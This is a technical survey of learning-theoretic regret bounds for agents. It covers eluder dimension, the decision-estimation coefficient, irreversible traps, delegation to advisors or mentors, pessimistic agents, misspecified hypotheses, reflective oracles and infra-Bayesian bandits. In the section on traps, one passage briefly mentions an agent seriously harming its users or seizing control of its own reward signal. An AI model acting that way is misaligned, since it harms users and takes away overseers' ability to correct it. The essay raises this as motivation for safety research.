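For agents, a class of environments can be hard to learn even when its VC and Littlestone dimensions are small. Suppose exactly one of N buttons gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. A learner that predicts 0 for every button until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the rewarding button, and both dimensions are 1. But an agent that has to find the button by pressing needs about N/2 presses on average.

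Eluder dimension, introduced by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, accounts for this difficulty. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which the rewards of the earlier actions never determine the reward of the next. More precisely, for each action, the class contains two reward functions that nearly agree on all the earlier actions but differ noticeably on this one. The buttons have an eluder dimension of N − 1. If rewards are a weighted sum of d features, the eluder dimension is roughly d, however many actions there are.

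The eluder dimension gives an upper bound on regret but not a lower bound, so an agent can sometimes learn quickly even when the dimension is large. For example, suppose we add a button that gives no reward but displays the number of the winning button. The eluder dimension doesn't fall, because the old list still meets the definition, but the agent now needs only one press to learn which button wins. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that later bounds of this type for MDPs also lack matching lower bounds.

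Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, use a quantity that gives bounds in both directions. The decision-estimation coefficient describes a game in which the agent starts with a reference model, an estimate of the environment that may be a mixture of several hypotheses. It chooses a probability distribution p over its possible decisions. An adversary then chooses the true model M, but under p the results from M must look almost the same as those from the reference model, to within a distance ε. The coefficient is

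dec(ε) = max over reference models, min over p, max over allowed M, of the average reward that p misses in M.

With the original buttons, p must give some button a probability of at most 1/N, and the adversary makes that button the winner. The agent then misses nearly all the reward and hardly ever sees evidence of it, so dec(ε) is close to 1 unless ε is less than about 1/√N. With the display button, the agent can expose a wrong estimate by pressing that button with a probability of about ε², so it misses only about ε² of the reward.

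Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's regret over T rounds is at least about T × dec(ε) with ε near √(1/T). They also give an algorithm whose regret is at most about T × dec(ε) with ε near √(ln|H|/T). Both bounds omit logarithmic factors. For a billion buttons without the display, the lower bound is roughly T until T gets close to a billion. With the display, the lower bound is roughly 1 and the upper bound is roughly 21.

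The remaining gap comes from ln|H|, which reflects how hard it is to estimate the model. For 2^100 models, this term makes ε about eight times larger in the upper bound than in the lower bound. The paper compares the coefficient's role to that of VC dimension. However, the theory assumes that the true model is in the class, and it concerns the amount of data needed, not computing time. In the paper's application to MDPs, each decision is a policy for a whole episode, after which the environment restarts, so the effects of a mistake never outlast the episode.

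### A password of 30 bits

Bounds that grow with the number of states are hopeless for a world with 10^100 joint states, however simply one can describe it. It would be much better if regret depended on the length of the description. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers a bound of the form

Regret(T) ≤ C K^α D^β T^γ, with γ less than 1,

up to logarithmic factors. Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the MDP, together with the rules that connect it to the agent's actions and observations. This seems reasonable because K measures how much information the agent has to learn, and Russo and Van Roy proved that regret in a bandit setting grows with the square root of that quantity.

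Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal that accepts 0s and 1s. In a 30-bit version, the terminal checks the digits after every 30 key presses. If they match the password, the terminal unlocks. Otherwise, it clears the entry and the agent starts again. The agent earns 1 per step while the terminal is unlocked and nothing while it is locked.

The description is short because it contains only these rules and the 30-bit password. The diameter D is also small, at 59, because after a wrong first digit it takes 29 more presses to finish the entry and 30 to type the password. (Kosoy gives 30, which is the distance from an empty entry.) But there are about 1.07 billion possible passwords, so trying them one by one takes about 537 million tries on average, or 16 billion key presses. No method does better if all passwords are equally likely, because each failed try rules out only one password. At first,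 that provides about a billionth of a bit of the 30 bits the agent needs.

After 8 billion presses, the agent has tried about a quarter of the passwords, and its regret, averaged over all possible passwords, is about 7 billion. With α = β = 1, γ = 1/2 and C = 1, the hoped-for bound is about 158 million. Larger constants could make the bound hold for 30 bits, but not for every length. Each extra bit doubles the search time, and when T doubles, T^γ grows by a factor of less than 2. For long passwords, K^α and D^β grow too slowly to make up the difference.

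The example is consistent with UCRL2's bound, which grows with the number of states, because the terminal has about a billion states, one for nearly every partial entry. It shows only that a short description and a small diameter don't guarantee fast learning.

Kosoy responds by asking which kinds of ignorance should count as regret. If every password is a separate hypothesis, regret compares the agent with someone who knows the password, and every agent does badly. One could instead use a single hypothesis under which the password is random. Even the best policy for that hypothesis has to guess, so an agent that tries the passwords in turn has no regret. The agent behaves the same way and earns the same expected reward in both cases.

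To draw this line in general, Kosoy uses sophistication, a measure that separates the structured part of a description from the random part. One considers all the ways of producing an object by running a program on an input, where the two together are at most c bits longer than K. The sophistication P is the length of the shortest program among them. For the terminal, the program contains the rules and the input contains the 30 digits. The revised hope is

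Regret(T) ≤ C P^α 2^(η(K + c − P)) D^β T^γ,

where η is another constant. The cost is now exponential in the random bits and polynomial in the structured ones. If η = 1 and we ignore c, the terminal's 30 random bits contribute a factor of about a billion, so it no longer contradicts the bound. A world with 10,000 bits of structure and 10 random bits would have a factor of only about 1,000 from the random part, whereas dividing by the prior weight would multiply the average regret by 2^10,010.

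Kosoy hasn't proved this bound, and she notes that the choice of c may need care. Sophistication is also uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity, so no general method can determine how much of a given world counts as random.

Another response is to assume that the environment contains no passwords. Even a small environment can contain one if the agent has to work out the state from its history. A 30-bit terminal that shows nothing until it unlocks needs only 60 internal states, which record how many digits the agent has entered and whether they are all correct so far. Ronca and De Giacomo study environments of this type and assume that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. This excludes the terminal, because random key presses unlock it about once in a billion tries. Kosoy considers the assumption an interesting start but clearly not general enough, since it also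 excludes any task in which an agent must get a long series of steps right before it sees a result.

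## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes cannot be undone?

The regret bounds for MDPs in the last section assume either a finite diameter or regular restarts, so the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Neither condition holds in a world with a trap, a transition that permanently lowers the reward the agent can obtain.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It has two environments, each with actions A and B. In the first, choosing A on the first step gives a reward of 1 on every step, and choosing B gives 0 on every step. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent does after the first step changes its reward.

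The agent has no evidence when it makes the choice, so it must choose A with the same probability p in both environments. Over T steps, its expected reward is pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is no more than T/2. The best policy for either environment earns T. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least T/2 in at least one environment, and tossing a fair coin gives a regret of exactly T/2 in both.

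A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent gets the evidence only after it has chosen. A prior doesn't help either, because it only determines which environment the agent will do badly in.

### Why the standard theory leaves traps out

Besides finite diameters and restarts, a third way to avoid the problem is to redefine regret, comparing the agent only with the best way of continuing from the states it has actually reached. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because every action there gives the same reward. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if an agent picks one of ten actions at random 1 per cent of the time, and one of the ten is always fatal, its chance of dying is one in 1,000 per step, or about 63 per cent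 over 1,000 steps.

These assumptions are reasonable for a program that plays Go, which can lose a game and start another, but not for surgery or flying an expensive spacecraft. Training in a simulator helps only to the extent that the simulator matches reality. Many outcomes that worry alignment researchers are also traps. If an agent seriously harms its users or seizes control of its own reward signal, nobody may be able to correct it afterwards.

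Other agents create traps too, because they remember. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that if nobody can erase their memories, the environment is irreversible by design. (If somebody can, that breaks the usual theory in other ways.)

### Finding the best gamble

The Bayes-optimal policy still exists when there are traps, so matching it could serve as a weaker goal. Without traps, an agent can approach it fairly easily by posterior sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs and repeats. Given an explicit list of small MDPs, this takes polynomial time and is nearly Bayes-optimal in the long run. With traps, this method fails because the agent will sooner or later act on a hypothesis under which a fatal action looks good.

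*Learning is planning* (2012) reports that an agent can often efficiently achieve approximately Bayes-optimal behaviour on all but a polynomial number of steps, but that achieving it on every step is intractable. When there are traps, a single bad step among those exceptions may cause irreversible harm.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps, even for a few deterministic hypotheses. The claim goes back to Kosoy's forum post *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, where she posed it as a question. She later added a link to an answer on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists, and reported that the hardness already applies to errors of about 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

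A reduction from satisfiability shows how this can happen. For the earlier formula, (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r), the reduction creates one hypothesis per clause, each with probability 1/3. In three steps, the agent sets p, then q, then r. As soon as it satisfies the true hypothesis's clause, it enters a state with reward 1 forever. If it sets all three variables without satisfying that clause, it gets 0 forever. Making p and r true and q false succeeds under all three hypotheses, but making all three variables true fails under the last one.

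Until the agent reaches the good state, its observations are the same under every hypothesis, and after that its actions don't matter. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a single assignment, and its expected long-run reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. With N clauses, the best policy scores 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/N if it isn't. An efficient method for finding a policy that scores less than 1/N below the best would also solve satisfiability efficiently.

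"A small number" here means one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With ten deterministic hypotheses, a planner only has to track which of them are still possible. There are 1,024 subsets to consider, so it can find the best policy by ordinary methods.

For an explicit list of N deterministic hypotheses, the problem is no harder than NP. Observations can split the list at most N − 1 times, so a complete plan has a short description, and a checker can calculate its expected reward in polynomial time. Random transitions make exact planning harder. If coin tosses that the agent can see replace the Falsifier's moves in the game version of satisfiability, the agent can be certain of success only if the Verifier has a winning strategy, so finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard. This agrees with *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, which proves that planning over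 a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't observe the full state. Here the hidden part of the state is which hypothesis is true.

Another possible guarantee is a fraction of the Bayes-optimal reward. With N hypotheses, an agent can always get at least 1/N of it by acting on the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and achievable reward. An efficient agent can't do much better in the worst case, assuming P ≠ NP. One hard case is picking dots in a drawing so that no two are joined. Suppose there are N dots and one equally likely hypothesis for each, under which the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it picks that dot and none of the dots joined to it. The best expected reward is then the size of the largest unconnected set divided by N. David Zuckerman showed that approximating that size within a factor of N^0.99 is NP-hard.

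These results allow any list of hypotheses, even a contrived one. It is still unclear which restrictions on the list would make good approximations feasible without excluding realistic traps. Kosoy's work on metacognitive agents, which experiment with programs before they act on the world, is one attempt to find out.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can avoid traps only if it has prior knowledge, and that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do themselves. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so she proposes letting the agent hand over individual steps to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

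In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. An advisor can meet these conditions and still be quite bad at the task. For example, an advisor who plays the machines at random meets them in a bandit problem, where no action is fatal, so an agent that always delegated would learn nothing useful. The agent also needs a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

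Since the advisor never enters traps, any action it sometimes takes must be safe. The agent uses posterior sampling, but before each action it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would sometimes take that action in this state. If any of them doesn't, the agent delegates. If the advisor then takes the action, that rules out any hypothesis under which it never would. If the advisor keeps doing something else, the hypothesis the agent was following becomes less plausible. With ε = 0.1, the probability under this hypothesis of 44 delegations in that state without the action is less than 1 per cent.

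Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so T = 1/(1 − γ) serves as the time horizon. She proves that the average regret per step is at most a constant times T^(−1/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly as T^(1/4). If both constants were 1, a horizon of 100 million steps would give an average regret of at most 0.01 per step and about 100 delegations.

But the constants matter a lot, because the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). Suppose there are ten actions, ε is 0.1, recoverable mistakes do little harm (1 on the scale Kosoy uses), and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. With ten hypotheses, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 92 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about 184 trillion steps. *Entropic regret I deterministic MDPs* begins a series that aims to replace the number of hypotheses with finer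 measures, such as the entropy of the prior. The agent also has to know the horizon in advance.

The condition on the advisor may be an even bigger problem. A person supervising an unfamiliar machine can hardly promise never to make an irreversible mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover an advisor who makes one such mistake in a million steps. The agent would treat the mistaken action as safe.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

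Kosoy's theorem assumes a finite number of states, but a real agent may never see the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

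Similarity alone isn't enough. The paper proves that any algorithm whose rate of questions falls to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so a question about one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million rounds. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks a question and can only guess. The similarity assumption limits the risk from each wrong guess. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and safety changes as fast as the proof allows, a wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

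The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. The agent runs an ordinary online learner that predicts the mentor's action. If the current input is close to an earlier one for which the mentor chose the predicted action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learner makes few mistakes, and each one adds little risk because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. As T grows, the total additional risk of catastrophe goes to zero.

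Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this from survival to reward, using an algorithm for MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. The algorithm's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T. The extension works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the safety bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions, including functions that represent the probability of moving to particular states.

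This regret is relative to the mentor, so a mentor who causes catastrophes makes the guarantee worthless. Kosoy's agent, in contrast, can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre advisor. Plaut and colleagues' method also depends on measuring similarity correctly. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat an unfamiliar case as familiar. The agent needs a reliable way to tell how much a new case differs from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know how fast safety can change.

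### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep AIXI's broad range of hypotheses but change how the agent uses them. At each step, the agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.

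In the two-environment example, if both environments are in the set, each action has a worst case of zero, so the agent defers to a mentor. It also defers when, under a randomly sampled model of the world and the mentor, the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, and the true mentor among its models of mentors.

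Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety result for any event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause the event, even if its designers never thought of it.

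The proof uses a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set, so the worst case for causing E is zero reward. Leike and Hutter's punishing environment worked the same way against AIXI, but here the designers want this effect because it keeps the agent away from anything unprecedented.

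The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the model that punishes E. If that model takes 50 bits to describe, w is roughly 10^−15, so to keep the risk below 1 per cent the agent can leave out only about 10^−17 of the probability. Letting the mentor act first can make the true model much more probable, but if E itself takes 20 bits to describe, the agent still can't leave out more than about one part in 100 million. A given β therefore protects better against events with simple descriptions than against complicated ones.

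The theorem applies to good events too, so a very pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to do something new and useful. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealization because it is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

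### Expanding a safe set

An agent can sometimes do without a mentor if it starts with some actions or places that it knows to be safe. Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the slope of the ground changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the slope under the rover is 20 degrees, everywhere within 5 metres is safe. The rover can drive 4 metres, measure again and add the new area to its map. It never enters a place it hasn't already shown to be safe, so with exact measurements and correct assumptions, it never tips over. It must also check that it can get back, because driving into a crater is an irreversible mistake if the rover can't climb out, even if the crater floor is flat.

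Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012 and Turchetta and colleagues in 2016 developed methods for safe exploration along these lines. Plaut and colleagues (2024) note that both use Bayesian inference and that neither comes with a regret bound. If the best place for the rover to work lies beyond a ridge that it can't prove safe, it will stay on the near side forever, and its regret will grow in proportion to time. The approach also requires danger to increase gradually enough to detect from nearby measurements, and in the two-environment example there is nothing nearby to measure.

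### How often the agent must ask

The table compares how many requests for help each bound allows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In Plaut and colleagues' work, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Method | Growth with T | One million steps | One trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | T^(1/4) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), n = 1 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10 billion |
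| Plaut and colleagues (2024), n = 10 | T^(41/42) | 720,000 | 518 billion |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), n = 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 1 billion |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), n = 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 285 billion |
| Cohen and Hutter | no rate given | – | – |
| Safe-set expansion | no requests | 0 | 0 |

Kosoy's bound grows far more slowly than the others because her agent only has to distinguish among a finite number of hypotheses. The bound also grows faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so it would be much worse for a long list. For the 2025 algorithm, the share of steps on which the agent may ask for help is about T^(−1/(2n + 2)) after T steps in n dimensions. With one dimension, this falls to 1 per cent after 100 million steps. With ten, it takes 10^44 steps, so over any realistic lifetime the agent could ask very often and still stay within the bound. These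 are upper limits, and an agent whose situations fall into a few familiar clusters could need far less help.

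## What if the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Kosoy's delegating agent can avoid traps only if the true environment is among its hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same requirement. Real agents can rarely meet this requirement, because an agent usually has to be able to simulate a hypothesis to plan with it, and the real world contains the agent's own computer along with everything else. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it.

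Unlimited computing power wouldn't fully solve the problem. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes.

### How Bayesian updating can fail

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. Something too complicated for the agent to model, such as the mood of a crowd, determines the odd-numbered bits. The agent has two hypotheses and considers them equally likely. Under hypothesis A, the even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin toss.

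In the first 200 bits, all 100 even ones are 0, and 30 of the 100 odd ones are 1. Hypothesis A gives this sequence a probability of 0.9^30 × 0.1^70, or about 4 × 10^−72. Hypothesis B gives it 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. The agent now favors B at odds of about 150 billion to 1, so it gives the next even bit a 50% chance of being 1, although it has never seen an even bit equal to 1. If someone offers it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 when the next even bit is 0, it turns down a certain profit of 40 cents. It will keep turning down such offers as long as the odd bits behave this way.

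Hypothesis A was right about the even bits, but Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis on all its predictions, and A's bad predictions about the odd bits outweighed its good ones. When one hypothesis is true, Solomonoff's bound on mistakes shows that this can't go on for long.

One could add a hypothesis C, under which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. C would soon overtake B, and the agent would buy the ticket. But calling the odd bits fair coin tosses is still a claim about them. An agent that believes C will pay up to 50 cents for a $1 ticket on an odd bit, and anyone who can predict the crowd could sell the agent losing tickets indefinitely.

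### Competing with the best strategy

For classification, agnostic PAC learning handles the nonrealizable case by requiring the learner only to do nearly as well as the best rule in its class. One labeled example tests every rule in the class, including those the learner isn't using. But an agent sees only what follows from its own actions, and the environment may react to them. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a permanent discount to customers who were polite on their first visit. An agent that was rude on its first visit will never get the discount, and it can't find out what it would have earned by being polite.

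*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reviews how far agnostic guarantees extend to agents. In bandit problems, an agent can compete with the best of a finite class of policies, but its regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. With 2^100 policies, and ignoring constants, the bound is vacuous until about 10^30 rounds have passed. For infinite classes, it is easy to prove that no such guarantee is possible in general. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually need an infeasible amount of data.

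Another approach accepts a loss of reward that depends on how far the true environment is from the nearest hypothesis. If the mismatch reduces reward by 0.01 per step, an agent loses 10,000 units over a million steps. Appel and Kosoy object that results of this kind typically require the nearest hypothesis to be a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in a particular region.

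### Two agents that model each other

Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. If H consists of the strategies that depend only on the last three rounds, Alice will generally need to remember more than three rounds to work out which one Bob is using. Her own strategy is then outside H, so Bob's assumption about her is false. Allowing longer memories in H doesn't solve the problem, because the learner again needs more memory than the strategies it is learning about.

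The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad, natural class of strategies that also contains good learners for that class. Each player could then give the other's actual strategy positive prior probability, which is the "grain of truth". The class of all computable strategies doesn't work, because the Bayes-optimal reply to a prior over all of them is generally not computable. Direct simulation also fails, because if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes.

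In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution that gives every agent access to a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

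Random answers keep the oracle from contradicting itself. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

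Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's class contains every environment that a randomized program with access to the oracle can run. The Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over this class can also be run using the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and each agent is among the other's hypotheses. They also showed that agents using posterior sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. An algorithm can approximate such an oracle more and more closely, but it cannot compute the oracle exactly or determine how close the approximation is.

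Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there are many different reflective oracles and that all the agents must use the same one, as if someone had designed them together. Suppose we change the program in the last example so that it asks the same question but does what the oracle predicts. The oracle is then right whether it answers yes or no, so two agents with different oracles could make opposite predictions about the same program, each with complete confidence.

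In a 2025 follow-up, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Their results cover games whose rules the players know and games whose rules they have to learn. The construction still relies on a reflective oracle. Kosoy and Pathak mention the recent progress with reflective oracles but consider the grain-of-truth problem still open.

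### Hypotheses that leave things open

In the bit example, the agent knew something true and useful, that every even-numbered bit is 0. It couldn't express this alone with a single probability distribution, which must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. It could do so with the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are coin tosses, in others they are all 1, and in others an opponent chooses them after studying the agent. Whatever the odd bits turn out to be, only a 1 in an even position counts against the hypothesis.

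Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy's group is developing, builds a decision theory on such sets. The agent values each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and it chooses the action with the highest value. A ticket that pays $1 if an even bit is 0 is worth $1. A ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 0 is worth nothing, because the set contains distributions in which that bit is always 1. A ticket that pays $1 if the same bit is 1 is also worth nothing, but the two tickets together are worth $1. No single probability distribution can give these values, because the separate values of the two tickets would then add up to $1.

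People sometimes value bets in a similar way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For each urn, most people value a bet that pays $100 on red the same as one on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. If someone thinks the chance of red in the second urn is anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the worst-case expected value of either bet is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

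Randomizing can help such an agent. Suppose each correct guess earns 1. For an odd-numbered bit, any definite guess earns 0 in the worst case. If the agent guesses by tossing a coin, and the bit can't depend on the toss, it earns 1/2 on average whatever the bit is. It can therefore guarantee an average of 0.75 per bit by always guessing 0 for even-numbered bits and tossing a coin for odd-numbered ones.

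To study learning, one gives the agent a class of these hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of distributions h(a) to every action a. In each round, the environment can pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis h* assigns to the chosen action, and it can take everything that has happened so far into account. The guaranteed value of an action and the regret are then

v(a) = min over P in h*(a) of the expected reward of a under P,

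Regret(T) = T × max over a of v(a) − expected total reward.

This compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do within the limits that hypothesis sets. A hypothesis now counts as true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. The agent still needs a true hypothesis in its class, but a partial one such as "the even bits are 0" is much easier to get right than a complete model of the crowd.

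### Bandits with an unpredictable part

Kosoy applies this to bandit problems, with the traffic lights in a small city as one example. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are constant but unknown. Drivers may choose between the beach and the cinema for any reason, including how the lights are set. The agent chooses the light settings each day, aiming to keep total waiting time low. The theory of bandits with random rewards doesn't apply, because the choice between beach and cinema follows no fixed distribution. The theory of bandits with adversarial rewards doesn't help either, because there are infinitely many settings and a small change in one could have a large effect on the traffic.

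Her theorem covers hypotheses that state linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8". Up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T, the regret after T rounds is at most

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

where Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations in each. S lies between 0 and 1. It is close to zero when an equation only just touches the range of possible outcomes, so that a small error in the equation greatly changes which outcomes it allows. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in different directions. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that both R and S have to appear in some form. If trying the wrong action always produces clearly different outcomes from the ones the agent expected, the regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

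The restriction to equations matters because learning can be very slow with inequalities, such as "this combination averages at most 0.8". Each outcome rules out only the hypotheses inconsistent with it, which may be a tiny share of them in many dimensions. Kosoy's lower bound on regret for one family of inequalities grows as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)) in D dimensions, which is T^0.9 in 21 dimensions. Ignoring constants, that bound is about 250,000 units of reward after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 when regret grows as √T.

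The agent also has to see more than its reward. If it sees only the reward, which is a single number, an equation about the average reward either fixes that average exactly, as in an ordinary bandit problem, or doesn't constrain it at all.

### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general classes of hypotheses by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent can miss without getting evidence that its estimate is wrong. When hypotheses involve sets, an environment can resemble a hypothesis without the reverse being true. For example, a sequence whose odd bits are all 0 fits the hypothesis "odd bits can be anything", but a sequence that fits this hypothesis may have odd bits that are 1. The robust version of the coefficient therefore checks whether everything the estimate predicts lies in or near the hypothesis's sets.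 It also replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still gets half the weight.

The table shows how the regret bounds depend on the rate at which the coefficient shrinks as ε, the permitted distance, goes to zero. It leaves out logarithmic factors and the regret due to estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
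|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The two bounds don't match, but together they determine when learning at a reasonable rate is possible. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the total estimation error grows more slowly than T, some algorithm's regret grows as T raised to a power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

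The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions lie outside the hypothesis's sets. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, so the odds can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most ln(2|H|/δ). For 2^100 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, this is about 77, however many rounds there are. Bayesian updating has a similar bound when one of the hypotheses describes the environment exactly.

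The market also needs a pessimist that bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action actually earns 0.8. The market can keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis, but an agent that relies on this prediction will overestimate the action's reward. The pessimist profits from such predictions until the market corrects them.

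The new bound grows in proportion to Z instead of Z² for the linear problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Appel and Kosoy also treat MDPs in which each action in each state has a set of possible results. They prove that with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Every episode starts afresh, so these results don't cover traps. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T and polynomially in H, S and A.

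### A fast algorithm and its limits

Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for one special case. The possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. As before, each hypothesis consists of linear equations, but these must now also be linear in the action. The algorithm's regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

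The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome it has learned to predict. In the simpler of two versions, it picks the action with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid and plays it for a block of n rounds. If the average outcome over the block falls inside the ellipsoid, the action has earned about as much as the algorithm predicted. If the average outcome falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen only about log n times.

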